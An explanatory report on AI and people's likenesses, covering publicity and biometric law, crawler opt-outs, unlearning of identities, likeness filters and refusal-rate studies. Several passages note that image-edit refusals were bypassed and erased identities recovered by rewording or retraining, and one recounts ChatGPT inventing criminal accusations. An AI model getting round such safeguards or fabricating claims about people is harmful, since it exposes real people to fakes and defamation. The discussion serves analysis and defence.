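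Another New York law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers". *Consent as Continuing Governance* points out that the definition covers only digital people who are not recognisable as a real individual. An advertiser who uses a real actor's replica therefore doesn't have to label it under this law, but does need her written consent under the older statute.

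Unions have gone further than legislatures in addressing training. The agreements below, including two SAG-AFTRA contracts, show how differently a contract can treat training and generation.

| Agreement | Training | Later outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fiverr's voice-over terms, 2019 and 2020 | No mention of AI; any purpose except commercials | No commercials unless the buyer pays for further rights |
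| Lovo's messages to Lehrman | "Research purposes only", which he understood as academic | No other use of the scripts |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television contract, 2026 | Producer must notify the union before discussing certain training licences with it, but needs no consent from the performer | Consent to each use of a replica, with limited exceptions, on a "reasonably specific description" |
| SAG-AFTRA commercials contract | No training on performers' data without consent | Consent and payment for replicas |

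Fiverr's terms are the most instructive of these because they are ordinary and predate the boom in generative AI. On their own, they would probably have allowed Lovo to train on the recordings but forbidden it to put them in a commercial. They don't settle whether a commercial counts as using the work if it features a cloned voice but contains none of the original recording. A contract written today can settle this with one sentence covering any voice derived from the recordings.

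The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so a studio cannot keep a game in production by replicating their voices.

All these agreements bind only the parties. If Lovo had sold its model to another company, Lehrman could not have sued the buyer for breach of contract and would have had to rely on the publicity statute.

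### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to the training stage. It requires a private company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of hand or face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court has held that they do not have to prove any further harm. Since 2024, repeated scans of one person by the same company have counted as a single breach.

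Scraping photographs is not enough for a claim under the Act, because a photograph is not a biometric identifier. The claim arises when software measures the faces in them. In 2020 a federal court allowed most of a case to proceed against IBM, which had used face measurements from Flickr photographs to build a research dataset. Clearview AI settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Act. According to Takhshid, it agreed to maintain a form that lets Illinois residents block their faces from its search results, including searches by police.

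Training an image generator probably doesn't involve a scan of face geometry, because the model learns to draw faces and may never produce a set of measurements for any one person. But a developer may first run face recognition over its data, for instance to remove duplicates, and that step looks much more like what IBM did. Voice cloning is also a closer fit, since many systems turn a speaker's recording into a string of numbers that describes her voice. A developer would reply that those numbers are used to imitate the speaker, not to identify her.

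Fine observes that a generator makes a new voice instead of capturing one, so even a successful claim would do little about outputs. An actor who signs an Illinois release allows a company to take her voiceprint without agreeing to anything the cloned voice may later say. An imitation made without a voiceprint would fall outside the Act.

### Is data about a person itself a likeness?

Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver, proposes to close the gap at the training stage by extending the tort of appropriation. She builds on the fact that courts have already extended it from names and pictures to voices, and then to a robot that merely evoked a person. Companies now know and exploit people mainly through data, so she argues that personally identifiable data forms a "digital persona" and that using it without permission appropriates a likeness. Taxi location records, for example,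 can reveal which drivers are Muslim, because those drivers stop at prayer times.

The theory has practical advantages for claimants. In most states a person can sue for appropriation without proving financial or emotional injury. She only has to be identifiable, even if nobody has yet identified her. The US Supreme Court has also made it harder to sue in federal court over privacy violations that lack a close historical counterpart. Appropriation, which dates from 1905, would supply one.

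Takhshid anticipates several objections. One is that almost everything is data about somebody, so she limits the claim to information that can identify a person. Another is that companies would obtain consent through standard forms that nobody reads. Critics also consider the privacy wrongs hard to reconcile with free speech. This is the most serious difficulty here, because journalists, historians and biographers also collect identifiable facts about people and profit from them. Takhshid contends that appropriation can survive constitutional challenge, as the other privacy wrongs have, but courts would have to distinguish a biography from a dataset.

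Applying the theory to AI training raises a further problem. Prosser distinguished a name used as a symbol of someone's identity from "a mere name", and Takhshid relies on his account of the wrong. A company that profiles a woman to sell to her uses her data because it is hers, but a developer training a general-purpose model usually does not care whose photograph it has, because any similar picture would do. The theory is therefore persuasive for profiling and for models built to reproduce particular people, but much less so for the holiday photographs in Case 2.

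Plaintiffs have already brought appropriation claims against Clearview, whose business depended on recognising each individual. If courts extended that approach to general training, consent to training would gain legal importance in the United States, which it now mostly lacks. It would still not settle claims over outputs, since a person who had licensed the use of her data could still sue over an advertisement she never approved.

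### The actor, the holiday photographs and the false biography

The actor in Case 1 has the strongest claim. The advertisement uses her face and voice to sell a product, which meets every element of a publicity claim in New York unless her release counts as written consent. The release permits training but does not mention advertising, so the customer would have to persuade a court that she agreed to advertising anyway. *No Doubt* suggests that courts will limit a licensee to the uses it bargained for.

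She could probably sue the company as well as the customer if the company sells access to her replica, as Lovo allegedly did. California and New York would not enforce a vague clause allowing replicas if she signed it without a lawyer or union. Under the NO FAKES bill, a release that does not reasonably describe the intended uses would not be a valid licence.

The woman in Case 2 has much less protection. The developer's scraping does not exploit her identity in public, and the Illinois law helps only if she has a sufficient connection with that state and the developer measured her face. The stranger's edit uses her likeness, but New York's statute does not cover it because he is not advertising or selling anything. She might have a claim against him in states that accept non-commercial advantage. She could argue that the company running the tool profits from such edits, but a court may well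 regard her picture as incidental to a service that edits millions of others.

If the edit is sexual and the stranger publishes it, the Take It Down Act lets her have it removed within 48 hours. If it degrades her in some other way, the NO FAKES bill would give her a claim against him for publishing a realistic picture, though probably not against the supplier of a general editing tool. The Danish proposal would also cover the sharing. None of these rules depends on whether she agreed to the training.

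The man in Case 3 has almost no claim under likeness law. The chatbot uses his name, but only to answer a question about him, and replica laws concern voices and appearances, not text. Defamation is the more natural claim, because the statement is false and damaging, but it is not an easy one. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The man in Case 3 would have a better argument if the user believed the biography, and better still if the user acted on it, for example by refusing him a job.

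## Opt-outs, data filtering and unlearning

A legal claim over an output usually comes after someone has made it, but some technical controls act earlier. An opt-out is a request that developers not use certain material, filtering removes material from a dataset before training, and unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Whether any of these controls helps a particular person depends on how a user would obtain her likeness.

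### Signals to crawlers

Site operators have used the robots.txt file since 1994 to set which crawlers may access their sites. An operator who wants to appear in AI search results but not in training data has to know which crawler is used for each purpose. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot and runs ChatGPT's search with OAI-SearchBot. An operator can block one and allow the other, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. This doesn't work when a company uses one crawler for both purposes.

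Newer signals cover how a page may be used after a crawler has fetched it. Several of the ten proposals that Hutiri and colleagues compare let an operator state separate preferences for training and for output. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, added such preferences to robots.txt with its Content Signals Policy. In July 2026 it began testing another field for how much a crawler may reuse. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that an operator can let a crawler store nothing, quote the page and link back, or summarise and reproduce the page in full.

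The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has found it hard to agree on a common vocabulary for AI preferences. It set up a working group in January 2025 and hoped to finish by that September. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants then raised fundamental objections, including that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) says the group moved from categories based on inputs to categories based on outputs in October 2025. The editors had removed the disputed terms on AI output by March 2026, according to the group's notes from that month.

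A version of the distinction is back in the September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, which does not yet represent the group's consensus. It has three categories:

- **Training** means using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- **AI use** means giving a file to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied the file directly.
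- **Search** means using a file to select material and direct people to it.

An operator could therefore refuse training and allow AI use, or the reverse. But refusing AI use only keeps a file from being used to produce an answer. It does not prohibit a model from depicting the person in the file, and it does not apply when a user attaches the file, as the stranger does in Case 2. The group has not decided whether pasting a link to a photograph counts as supplying it directly.

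If several parties state conflicting preferences, the most restrictive one prevails by default under the draft. A woman's refusal would then override the permission of the site that shows her picture, if she could attach her refusal to the file. But a contract can override the signal, so a photographer's licence to a developer would probably still stand.

### Whether crawlers comply

Keller and Thomson leave recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference. The evidence on whether crawlers comply is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI bots, with some violations committed by bots posing as others. It cites another that found major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. Research cited by Hutiri and colleagues suggests that compliance falls as the rules become stricter and that many bots seldom check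 robots.txt.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier figure. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits when robots.txt looks ineffective.

TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, reported by PPC Land, covers page fetchers, which are bots that load a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. About 15 per cent of the page fetchers it identified reached pages that European sites had marked as off limits. ChatGPT's page fetcher reached such pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a user prompts the visit. Perplexity agrees, while Anthropic promises that all its bots will respect the file. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, so its figures partly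 reflect disagreement about what the file covers. For the man in Case 3, this means a chatbot may read a page about him that the site's operator tried to close to bots.

Cloudflare can block crawlers before they reach a site, which is much more dependable than relying on an opt-out signal, at least against bots it can identify. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and user-directed agents from pages with advertisements on websites that newly join its network. The site's operator still decides whether to block them.

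### Refusals in a scraped image dataset

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for data owners' refusals in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The list had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025. It was too large to store in full, so the researchers studied subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million entries and kept only entries with English captions. They searched the captions, any text visible in the images and the files' metadata for copyright notices. For the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, they also classified the terms of service and analysed the robots.txt files.

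In the larger subset, 1.22 million of the 47.7 million images the researchers could still download, or 2.55 per cent, carried a copyright notice or claim, usually in the metadata. That implies about 122 million such images in the whole list. They also inspected 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, about 11 per cent. Around 60 per cent of the images from the top 50 domains came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping, though almost none of those terms mention AI.

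The robots.txt files mostly targeted AI crawlers by name. Of the images from sites whose files mentioned GPTBot, 93 per cent came from sites that barred it completely, while only about 4 per cent of the images from sites with a rule for all crawlers came from sites that barred them all. Developers who download the images listed in CommonPool do not normally identify themselves as GPTBot or any other named crawler, so a site can refuse OpenAI and still supply images to anyone who trains a model on the dataset.

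Many sites also banned Common Crawl's own bot, which respects robots.txt. Lee and colleagues suspect that operators added the ban after Common Crawl had already archived their pages. A list made from the archive still sends downloaders to those sites.

These figures show that objections are common and that dataset compilers often don't act on them. But the figures are a poor measure of how many people refused AI training. A copyright notice claims ownership of a photograph. It may have nothing to do with AI, and it doesn't record what the person in the picture wanted. The terms-of-service figures are also uncertain, because nearly half the images from the top 50 domains were stored by hosting companies or delivery networks on behalf of other sites. CommonPool gives the address of the image file but not of the page where it appeared, so a developer often cannot find out which site's terms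 apply, let alone who is in the picture.

### Who can opt out

Each opt-out belongs to whoever controls a particular site, file or account. The table covers the case of a woman who appears in a photograph her friend posted.

| Control | Who can set it | What the woman in the friend's photograph can do |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and signals added to it | The site's operator | Ask the operator |
| Copyright notice, watermark or metadata | Whoever controls the file, usually the photographer | Ask the friend |
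| Account setting on a social media platform | The account holder | Ask the friend |
| Objection form | The person objecting, but the company decides what it covers | Object, perhaps without any effect on this picture |

Even account holders often have to search for the opt-out control. In May 2026 the cybersecurity company Surfshark examined the ten most popular social media platforms, and PPC Land (2026) reports that eight of them allowed AI training by default. Opting out took 19 actions on TikTok, eight on Facebook or Instagram, and between three and five on Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest. Reddit offered no way to opt out. Discord was the only platform to state that it did not train on users' data.

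Meta's objection process shows how little opting out does for people in other users' pictures. Meta may ask European users why they object. According to a user's copy of the form, Meta promises not to use an objector's public information for future AI development, but warns that it may still process information about her if she appears in an image that someone else shares publicly. Meta may also process information about people who have never used its products. According to PolitiFact, if a user mentions a non-user in the caption of a public photograph, both the photograph and the caption could become training data.

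The right to object under the GDPR belongs to the person the data is about, whoever posted it, so this exception is hard to defend in principle. But to honour her objection in full, Meta would have to search other users' pictures for her face.

In July 2026 Meta's new image tool, Muse Image, let users mention any public Instagram account and generate pictures from its photographs unless the account's owner had opted out. Meta withdrew the feature after three days, conceding that it had "missed the mark" (Tubefilter, 2026). An opt-out from image generation is closer to what people worry about than an opt-out from training, but it would cover only the photographs in the woman's own account. Her friend's account would have a separate setting, and a stranger could save a photograph from either account and attach it to a request.

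### Filtering before training

A developer's best chance to exclude something is before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can treat a dataset like a database, finding an item and deleting it. After training, the item's influence is spread through the weights.

A developer can also keep the item and remove the details that identify someone. OpenAI's masking tool does this for names and other private details in text. Masking the names in captions stops users from prompting for a face by name. The model can still learn the face, though, and may reproduce it if a user describes the person or if the picture appears many times in the training data.

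Blurring a face before training removes the features most useful for recognition, but leaves the person's body, clothes, tattoos and surroundings, along with any name in the caption. Friends might still recognise the person if the model reproduced the whole picture. The model can also still learn how faces look in general from unblurred images, which is all it needs to edit a photograph that a user supplies.

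Deleting every picture of one person is harder, because the developer has to find them first. Searching captions for the person's name would miss many of them. Face recognition would find more, but the developer would need a photograph of the person to search with.

Lee and colleagues found that automatic filters can be unreliable. One watermark detector had precision and recall above 95 per cent on a standard test collection. On images from CommonPool, it found only about half of the watermarked pictures, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had no watermark. The detectors tended to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark. A developer that relied on one to respect photographers' refusals would miss many of them and discard many pictures unnecessarily.

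When a dataset consists of links to images, deleting a photograph from the web can keep it from later downloaders, unless another site has a copy. Only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smaller CommonPool subset were still available when the researchers tried to download them, although some links may have failed for reasons other than deletion. Deletion does not affect models already trained on the photograph.

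### What unlearning means

Suppose a developer has trained a model and then has to remove some of the data. The dependable way is to train a new model from the beginning without that data. Let D be the full dataset, F the part to forget, and A the training process. Then A(D) is the existing model and A(D \ F) is the model that the developer would have obtained without F. An unlearning method U should turn the existing model into something close to the retrained one, at much lower cost:

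U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D \ F)

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The comparison is therefore between the kinds of model each process tends to produce, and the aim is not to match one particular set of weights.

Bogen and colleagues divide the methods that aim at this standard into two groups. Some organise the training so that the developer can exclude the data completely by redoing only part of it. Others adjust the existing weights and come with a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is probably similar to a retrained model. Researchers developed nearly all of the second group for models that sort things into fixed categories, such as cats and dogs, and these methods do not transfer easily to generative AI.

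Most research on making an image model "unlearn" a person aims to stop the model from generating images of her, whatever data it learned to do so from. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal, which eliminates what the model learned from her pictures. After successful suppression, the weights can still contain what the model learned from those pictures, and the model can still be able to depict her even if removal succeeds.

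### Erasing a person from an image model

Many image models contain a text encoder, which turns a request into numbers, and an image generator, which uses those numbers to draw a picture. A developer can erase a person from the model by changing the weights of either part or by altering the numbers while the model runs.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one way to prepare training data for unlearning methods that change a model's weights. The method generates 64 pictures of the target person, then edits each one using a prompt that replaces the person's name with "a man" or "a woman". This produces pairs of similar pictures, one with the target's face and one without, and further training teaches the model to prefer the pictures without it.

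Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, leave the weights unchanged. They add a small network that rewrites the text encoder's numbers as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. By comparing requests that name the target with requests that do not, they find the direction in this list that represents the target. At each request, the system measures how far each word's features, z, lie in that direction, d, beyond their average μ for other requests. It then subtracts some or all of the excess:

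α = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

z′ = z − sαd

The strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes all of the excess. A request unrelated to the target gives an α near zero, so the system hardly alters it. This matters because a crude method that erases Barack Obama may also distort Joe Biden, whose name occurs in similar contexts.

### How researchers score an erasure

Researchers commonly test whether an image model has forgotten a celebrity by generating many pictures from prompts that name the person and running them through software that recognises celebrities. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines target accuracy as the share of pictures in which the software's best guess is that person, so a lower score is better. Researchers also measure how well the model can still depict other people, where a higher score is better.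 *Unlearn in Context* (2026) extends the test to erasing ten celebrities at once, using 2,000 generated images.

Shivam and colleagues combine the two goals by subtracting the damage to other people and to general requests from the change in the target. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight celebrity targets and four similar celebrities for each. The table shows their method, two from 2025 and two older ones. The first score compares whole images and the second compares only faces.

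| Method | What it changes | Whole-image score | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Feature Steering (2026) | Text encoder's numbers, at each request | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| Concept Steerers (2025) | Text encoder's numbers, at each request | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| SAeUron (2025) | Image generator's numbers, at each request | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| UCE (2024) | Weights, by direct calculation | 0.198 | 0.543 |
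| ESD (2023) | Weights, by further training | 0.262 | 0.138 |

The ranking depends heavily on which score is used. Concept Steerers comes second on whole images but last on faces, where its negative score means that the damage outweighed the erasure. The face score is more relevant to someone worried about her likeness. The researchers designed both the scores and the winning method, so the method's lead deserves some caution, particularly on whole images, where it is narrow.

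In a separate face comparison, generated pictures of the erased celebrities had an average similarity of 0.160 to the original model's pictures of them, against 0.760 for the similar celebrities. The difference is substantial, but the original model was inconsistent. Its pictures of the same person under different requests scored between about 0.15 and 0.66, so erasing the celebrities it drew worst proves little. The software also found no face in 20.8 per cent of the pictures of the erased celebrities, and a method that ruins a face can produce results much like those of one that replaces it with somebody else's.

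These studies test unlearning on famous people because a model must have learned to connect a name with facts about the person before researchers can erase that connection. Models have learned no such connection for most private individuals.

### Recovering an erased person

Users can sometimes recover an erased identity by describing the person without naming her, or by wording the request in a way that the erasure did not cover. Shivam and colleagues found that "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, so their system would partly catch that description but might miss a vaguer one.

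Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, explain why it is difficult to stop an image model from drawing a particular subject. Strong changes to the model tend to damage unrelated pictures, while cautious changes leave gaps that users can exploit. Their method trains the text encoder until a second network cannot distinguish requests for the unwanted subject from similar harmless ones. If no such network could tell them apart, the model would be no more likely to draw the subject in response to one group of requests than the other. This guarantee applies only to the kinds of request considered, and users may think of others.

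Access to the model matters even more. Counterfactual Feature Steering works while a company runs the model on its own servers, but Shivam and colleagues state that it is "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism". Someone who controls the software can switch it off. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can also use photographs to train the model to depict the person again, as users already do with people the model originally couldn't depict.

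### Why removing data may not prevent an output

Retraining a model without certain data guarantees that this data did not influence the new model, but Bogen and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing about what the model can produce, because generative models combine patterns from many sources. In their example, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws someone very like him, since the model has learned about masks, webs and red and blue costumes from other data.

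The argument is weaker for a private person's face, which a user cannot assemble from a few familiar parts. If a developer removed every picture of a particular woman from the training data, typing her name would almost certainly not produce her face. The argument is stronger for text, as the false biography in Case 3 shows, and it is also strong where other people's pictures remain in the data or where the user supplies the likeness.

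A person's request to have her data deleted is separate from her wish not to appear in a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under the GDPR may have nothing to do with suppressing outputs.

### An illustration with 300 pictures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset contains 300 pictures of a woman with captions that name her, and that the model's imitation threshold, the number of such pictures it needs to depict her by name, is 200.

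She opts out through her own social media account, and the developer leaves out the 80 pictures she posted. The other 220 come from newspapers, event photographers and friends. Since 220 is above the threshold, a user who types her name still gets a recognisable face. To get below the threshold, she would need to remove more than 100 pictures, but she controls only 80. If the opt-out covered 250 pictures, only 50 would remain, and the user would probably get a stranger's face, or at most a faint resemblance.

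Unlearning leads to the same result. Suppose the developer has already trained on all 300 pictures and then perfectly unlearns her 80. By definition, the model now behaves like one trained on the other 220, so it can still depict her. To stop it, the developer would have to unlearn at least 21 more pictures, which belong to other people, or suppress her identity directly.

None of this affects a stranger who uploads a photograph of her, whether the training data contains 300 pictures of her, 50 or none.

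A developer can try to suppress a likeness there too. *IREU* (2026) modifies portrait generators that work from an uploaded photograph. It changes the part of the model that processes the photograph so that a chosen person's face is converted into an invented one, while other people's faces should stay unchanged. Researchers call this unlearning, although it need not involve removing any training data. The developer needs examples of the woman's face to make the model handle it differently from other faces, and the protection lasts only while the stranger uses that developer's altered model.

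## Likeness filters and blocklists

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what users request and what the model produces without changing the weights. A likeness filter blocks depictions of real or listed people. A blocklist, like the one OpenAI keeps for ChatGPT, blocks listed names or details. Neither depends on the training data, so the company can block pictures of a woman whether she agreed to training on her photographs or appears nowhere in its data.

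### The path of a request

When a user uploads a photograph of a politician to an image service and types her name and the scene he wants, the service can stop the request at four points.

A generator can first check the text of a request against a blocklist or with a classifier, a model trained to sort requests into allowed and forbidden ones. This catches plain requests for a named celebrity but misses unusual spellings, nicknames and descriptions without a name. It also misses users who attach a photograph and never type a name.

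The second check is on the photograph. The service can use face recognition software to compare the face in it with those of protected people. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro refuses to edit photographs of public figures such as Elon Musk, but that most of the researchers' attempts to get past the check succeeded. A face check protects only people on the list, and only when their faces are visible. If a picture showed the woman in Case 2 from behind, friends might recognise her by a tattoo, but face recognition software would not.

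The model itself may also refuse a request because its developer trained it to. Such refusals often depend on the requested change, not on who is in the picture. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) prints examples in which a model refused to alter someone's apparent race or sexual orientation. The refusals cited stereotyping and discrimination and did not mention who the person was or whether she had agreed. This kind of refusal needs no list and protects a private woman as well as a film star, so it could stop the degrading edit in Case 2. It would probably not stop a flattering picture of her in an advertisement, because nothing in the picture itself is objectionable.

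Finally, the service can examine the finished picture before the user receives it. This can catch a celebrity whom the user described without naming, or whose face the model drew unprompted, but the company pays to generate pictures it then discards. *ReVision* (2026) describes a system that replaces the face instead of refusing. Celebrity recognition software scored its test pictures of Donald Trump at 0.93 before the replacement and zero afterwards, whereas an earlier method left a score of 0.22. The software compares faces only with known celebrities, so it could not detect whether the new face resembled a private person.

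Companies disclose little about which of these checks they use, and outsiders usually learn only that the service refused a request. Google states that its celebrity filters cover both prompts and finished images. OpenAI's documentation for the image model DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures, and only the description of prompt rewriting mentions intellectual property.

### How often image models refuse

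In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues measured the combined effect of these checks on text requests by sending the same 1,809 prompts to 14 image models. They reached 11 proprietary models through the companies' own interfaces and ran three open-weight models themselves. They used nine prompts for each of 201 celebrities, characters and logos, three that gave the name and six that did not. They did not upload any photographs, so the results provide no evidence about the second check.

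The open-weight models refused no requests. Among the proprietary models, refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent for Stability AI's three models to about 50 per cent for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Models from the same company had similar rates, which suggests that they share filters.

Naming the subject made the greatest difference. The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80 per cent of prompts that named their subject, and nearly all such prompts when the subject was not a logo. On average, the 14 models refused 7 to 8 per cent of prompts that only described the subject. About 27 per cent of those prompts produced something recognisable, compared with about half of the prompts that used a name.

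The celebrity results differ from the rest. The test included 46 celebrities, and the table gives results for ten of the models. The table's last two columns cover only prompts that described a celebrity in about 30 words without naming them.

| Model | Refusals, all prompts | Recognisable images, all prompts | Refusals, described celebrities | Recognisable images, described celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
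| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 39% | 12% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 1% | 20% |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 1% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open weights) | 0% | 44% | 0% | 15% |
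| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 1% |

Across all 14 models, about 8 per cent of the 30-word descriptions produced a recognisable celebrity. Filters probably explain little of why that figure is so low. FLUX.1-dev and Runway's model refused none of these prompts, yet only 1 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's images and 2 per cent of Runway's were recognisable. Vague descriptions are a likelier explanation. The one for Daniel Craig mentions a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, piercing blue eyes and a strong jawline, which fits many men. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output.

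The wording of a description can affect whether a model refuses it, even when it contains no name. Nano Banana refused 39 per cent of the 30-word celebrity descriptions but only 4 per cent of the keyword lists. Its figures are less certain than the others because Google's interface returned no specific code for blocked content, so the researchers had to count an "unknown" error as a refusal.

Google says it uses celebrity filters, but its two Imagen models refused more than 5 per cent of prompts in only one category, superheroes and villains. The filters may cover few of the celebrities tested, or they may change the picture instead of refusing the prompt.

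The weakest part of the study is its automatic detector, a model that judged whether each picture contained anything recognisable. On a separate set of 14,809 images that people had labelled, it was right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for always answering "no". Its scores imply that it missed about one in seven of the images it should have flagged and that about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Some of these may not have been real mistakes, because people had labelled each image for one particular subject, while the detector looked for any recognisable subject. False alarms must also have been much rarer for celebrities, since the detector found one in only 8 per cent of the images. It may still have missed less famous people.

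The refusal rates do not depend on the detector, but they may be somewhat high because the researchers added labels such as "real-life celebrity" to prompts that gave a name, possibly making them easier to block. Refusals were only about 1.2 times as common for the more popular subjects as for the "less mainstream" ones. This is weak evidence that filters protect lesser-known people almost as well, because a language model chose the "less mainstream" subjects and could suggest only people and characters it had already learned about.

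### The names ChatGPT would not print

Blocking a name can also stop people from discussing the person it belongs to. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT produced an error message and ended the chat instead of printing the name David Mayer (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). Users then found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza (Willison, 2024, *3rd December 2024*). A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

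At least two of the names belonged to people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact been the whistleblower. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and put a filter on his name. ChatGPT had also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

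The filter blocked every mention of the men, true or false, and of anyone who shared their names. 404 Media found that the block applied wherever a blocked name appeared in a conversation, and that nobody could tell which David Mayer it concerned. OpenAI described the David Mayer error as a glitch, and the name soon worked again, but the other five names remained blocked.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* criticises such blocks as a way for the company to avoid nuisance threats. The criticism is strongest for public figures, because users have good reason to ask about a mayor or a prominent law professor. The man in Case 3 might accept such a block, but Willison notes that this one affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface other businesses use to access OpenAI's models. If a block on his name worked the same way, those businesses' products could still invent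 a criminal record for him.

A conspicuous block can also draw attention to the person it protects. A commenter on *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* argues that OpenAI invited people to speculate by confirming that it had a tool for hiding names but refusing to discuss who had requested the block. Blocking a single false detail, as OpenAI can now do for public figures, is far less conspicuous.

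### Matching faces against a list

Faces are less ambiguous than names, but a long list of them raises a similar problem. Face recognition software represents each face as a list of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. It reports a match when the score is above a cut-off that the company sets. Occasionally, photographs of two different people score above the cut-off, which is called a false match.

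Let *f* be the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* the number of people on the protected list. An innocent face, meaning one that belongs to nobody on the list, passes a single comparison with probability 1 − f. The chance that it triggers at least one match somewhere in the list is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is one in a million. P is then about 1 per cent with 10,000 people enrolled and rises to about 63 per cent with a million. With a million enrolled, the service would mistake most ordinary users' faces for somebody else's.

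The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same risk and that the comparisons are independent. Neither is true of real faces, because relatives look alike, and some people resemble many others while a few resemble nobody. Even without independence, P cannot exceed f × N, which is 1 per cent for the smaller list of 10,000 people. For the larger list, the face of someone who isn't on it still produces one false match on average. If false matches cluster, fewer people will trigger them, but those people will trigger several, and the service may refuse nearly all their photographs. A man who closely resembles a film star could be unable to edit his own wedding pictures.

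Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is high when few uploads show a protected person. Suppose users upload a million photographs, 1,000 of which show someone on the blocklist, and the software finds 900 of these. It will also wrongly flag about 9,990 of the others, so only about one flagged photograph in twelve will show a protected person.

The company could choose a stricter cut-off. If *f* were one in 100 million, an innocent face would have only a 1 per cent chance of matching anyone among a million people. But the software would miss more genuine matches, especially with generated faces, which are often imperfect likenesses, particularly after repeated edits. Friends might still recognise someone the software missed.

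Requiring a second kind of evidence also reduces false matches. If a voice check had an independent error rate of one in 1,000, requiring both face and voice to match the same person would cut the 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. But the system would then miss a fake that combined her face with someone else's voice. Meta uses a different kind of additional evidence. According to its *Testing new ways to combat scams*, it compares a face in an advertisement with public figures' profile pictures only if it already suspects that the advertisement is a scam.

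### The price of joining the list

A company cannot recognise a face it has no record of, so a person who wants a filter to block her likeness has to let the company store a template of it. The blocklist is therefore a database of biometric data, and if it leaks, she cannot replace her data as she could a password. Being on the list may also reveal that she has had trouble with deepfakes.

YouTube's likeness detection tool searches new videos for the faces of people who have enrolled. To enroll, a person must submit a government identity document and a short video of her face. YouTube makes a template from that video and from images of her in her own uploads. It keeps the template, the video and her full legal name for up to three years after she last signs in, and deletes them if she turns the tool off. Staff who review her removal requests may see a picture from the video.

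Enrolling does not permit YouTube to train on the data for other purposes. A separate, optional checkbox lets the company use an enrolled person's face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and she can change her choice later. YouTube also promises not to train Google's generative models on the data without her consent. This separation is sensible because someone who enrolls to avoid imitation should not have to contribute to the tools that imitate people.

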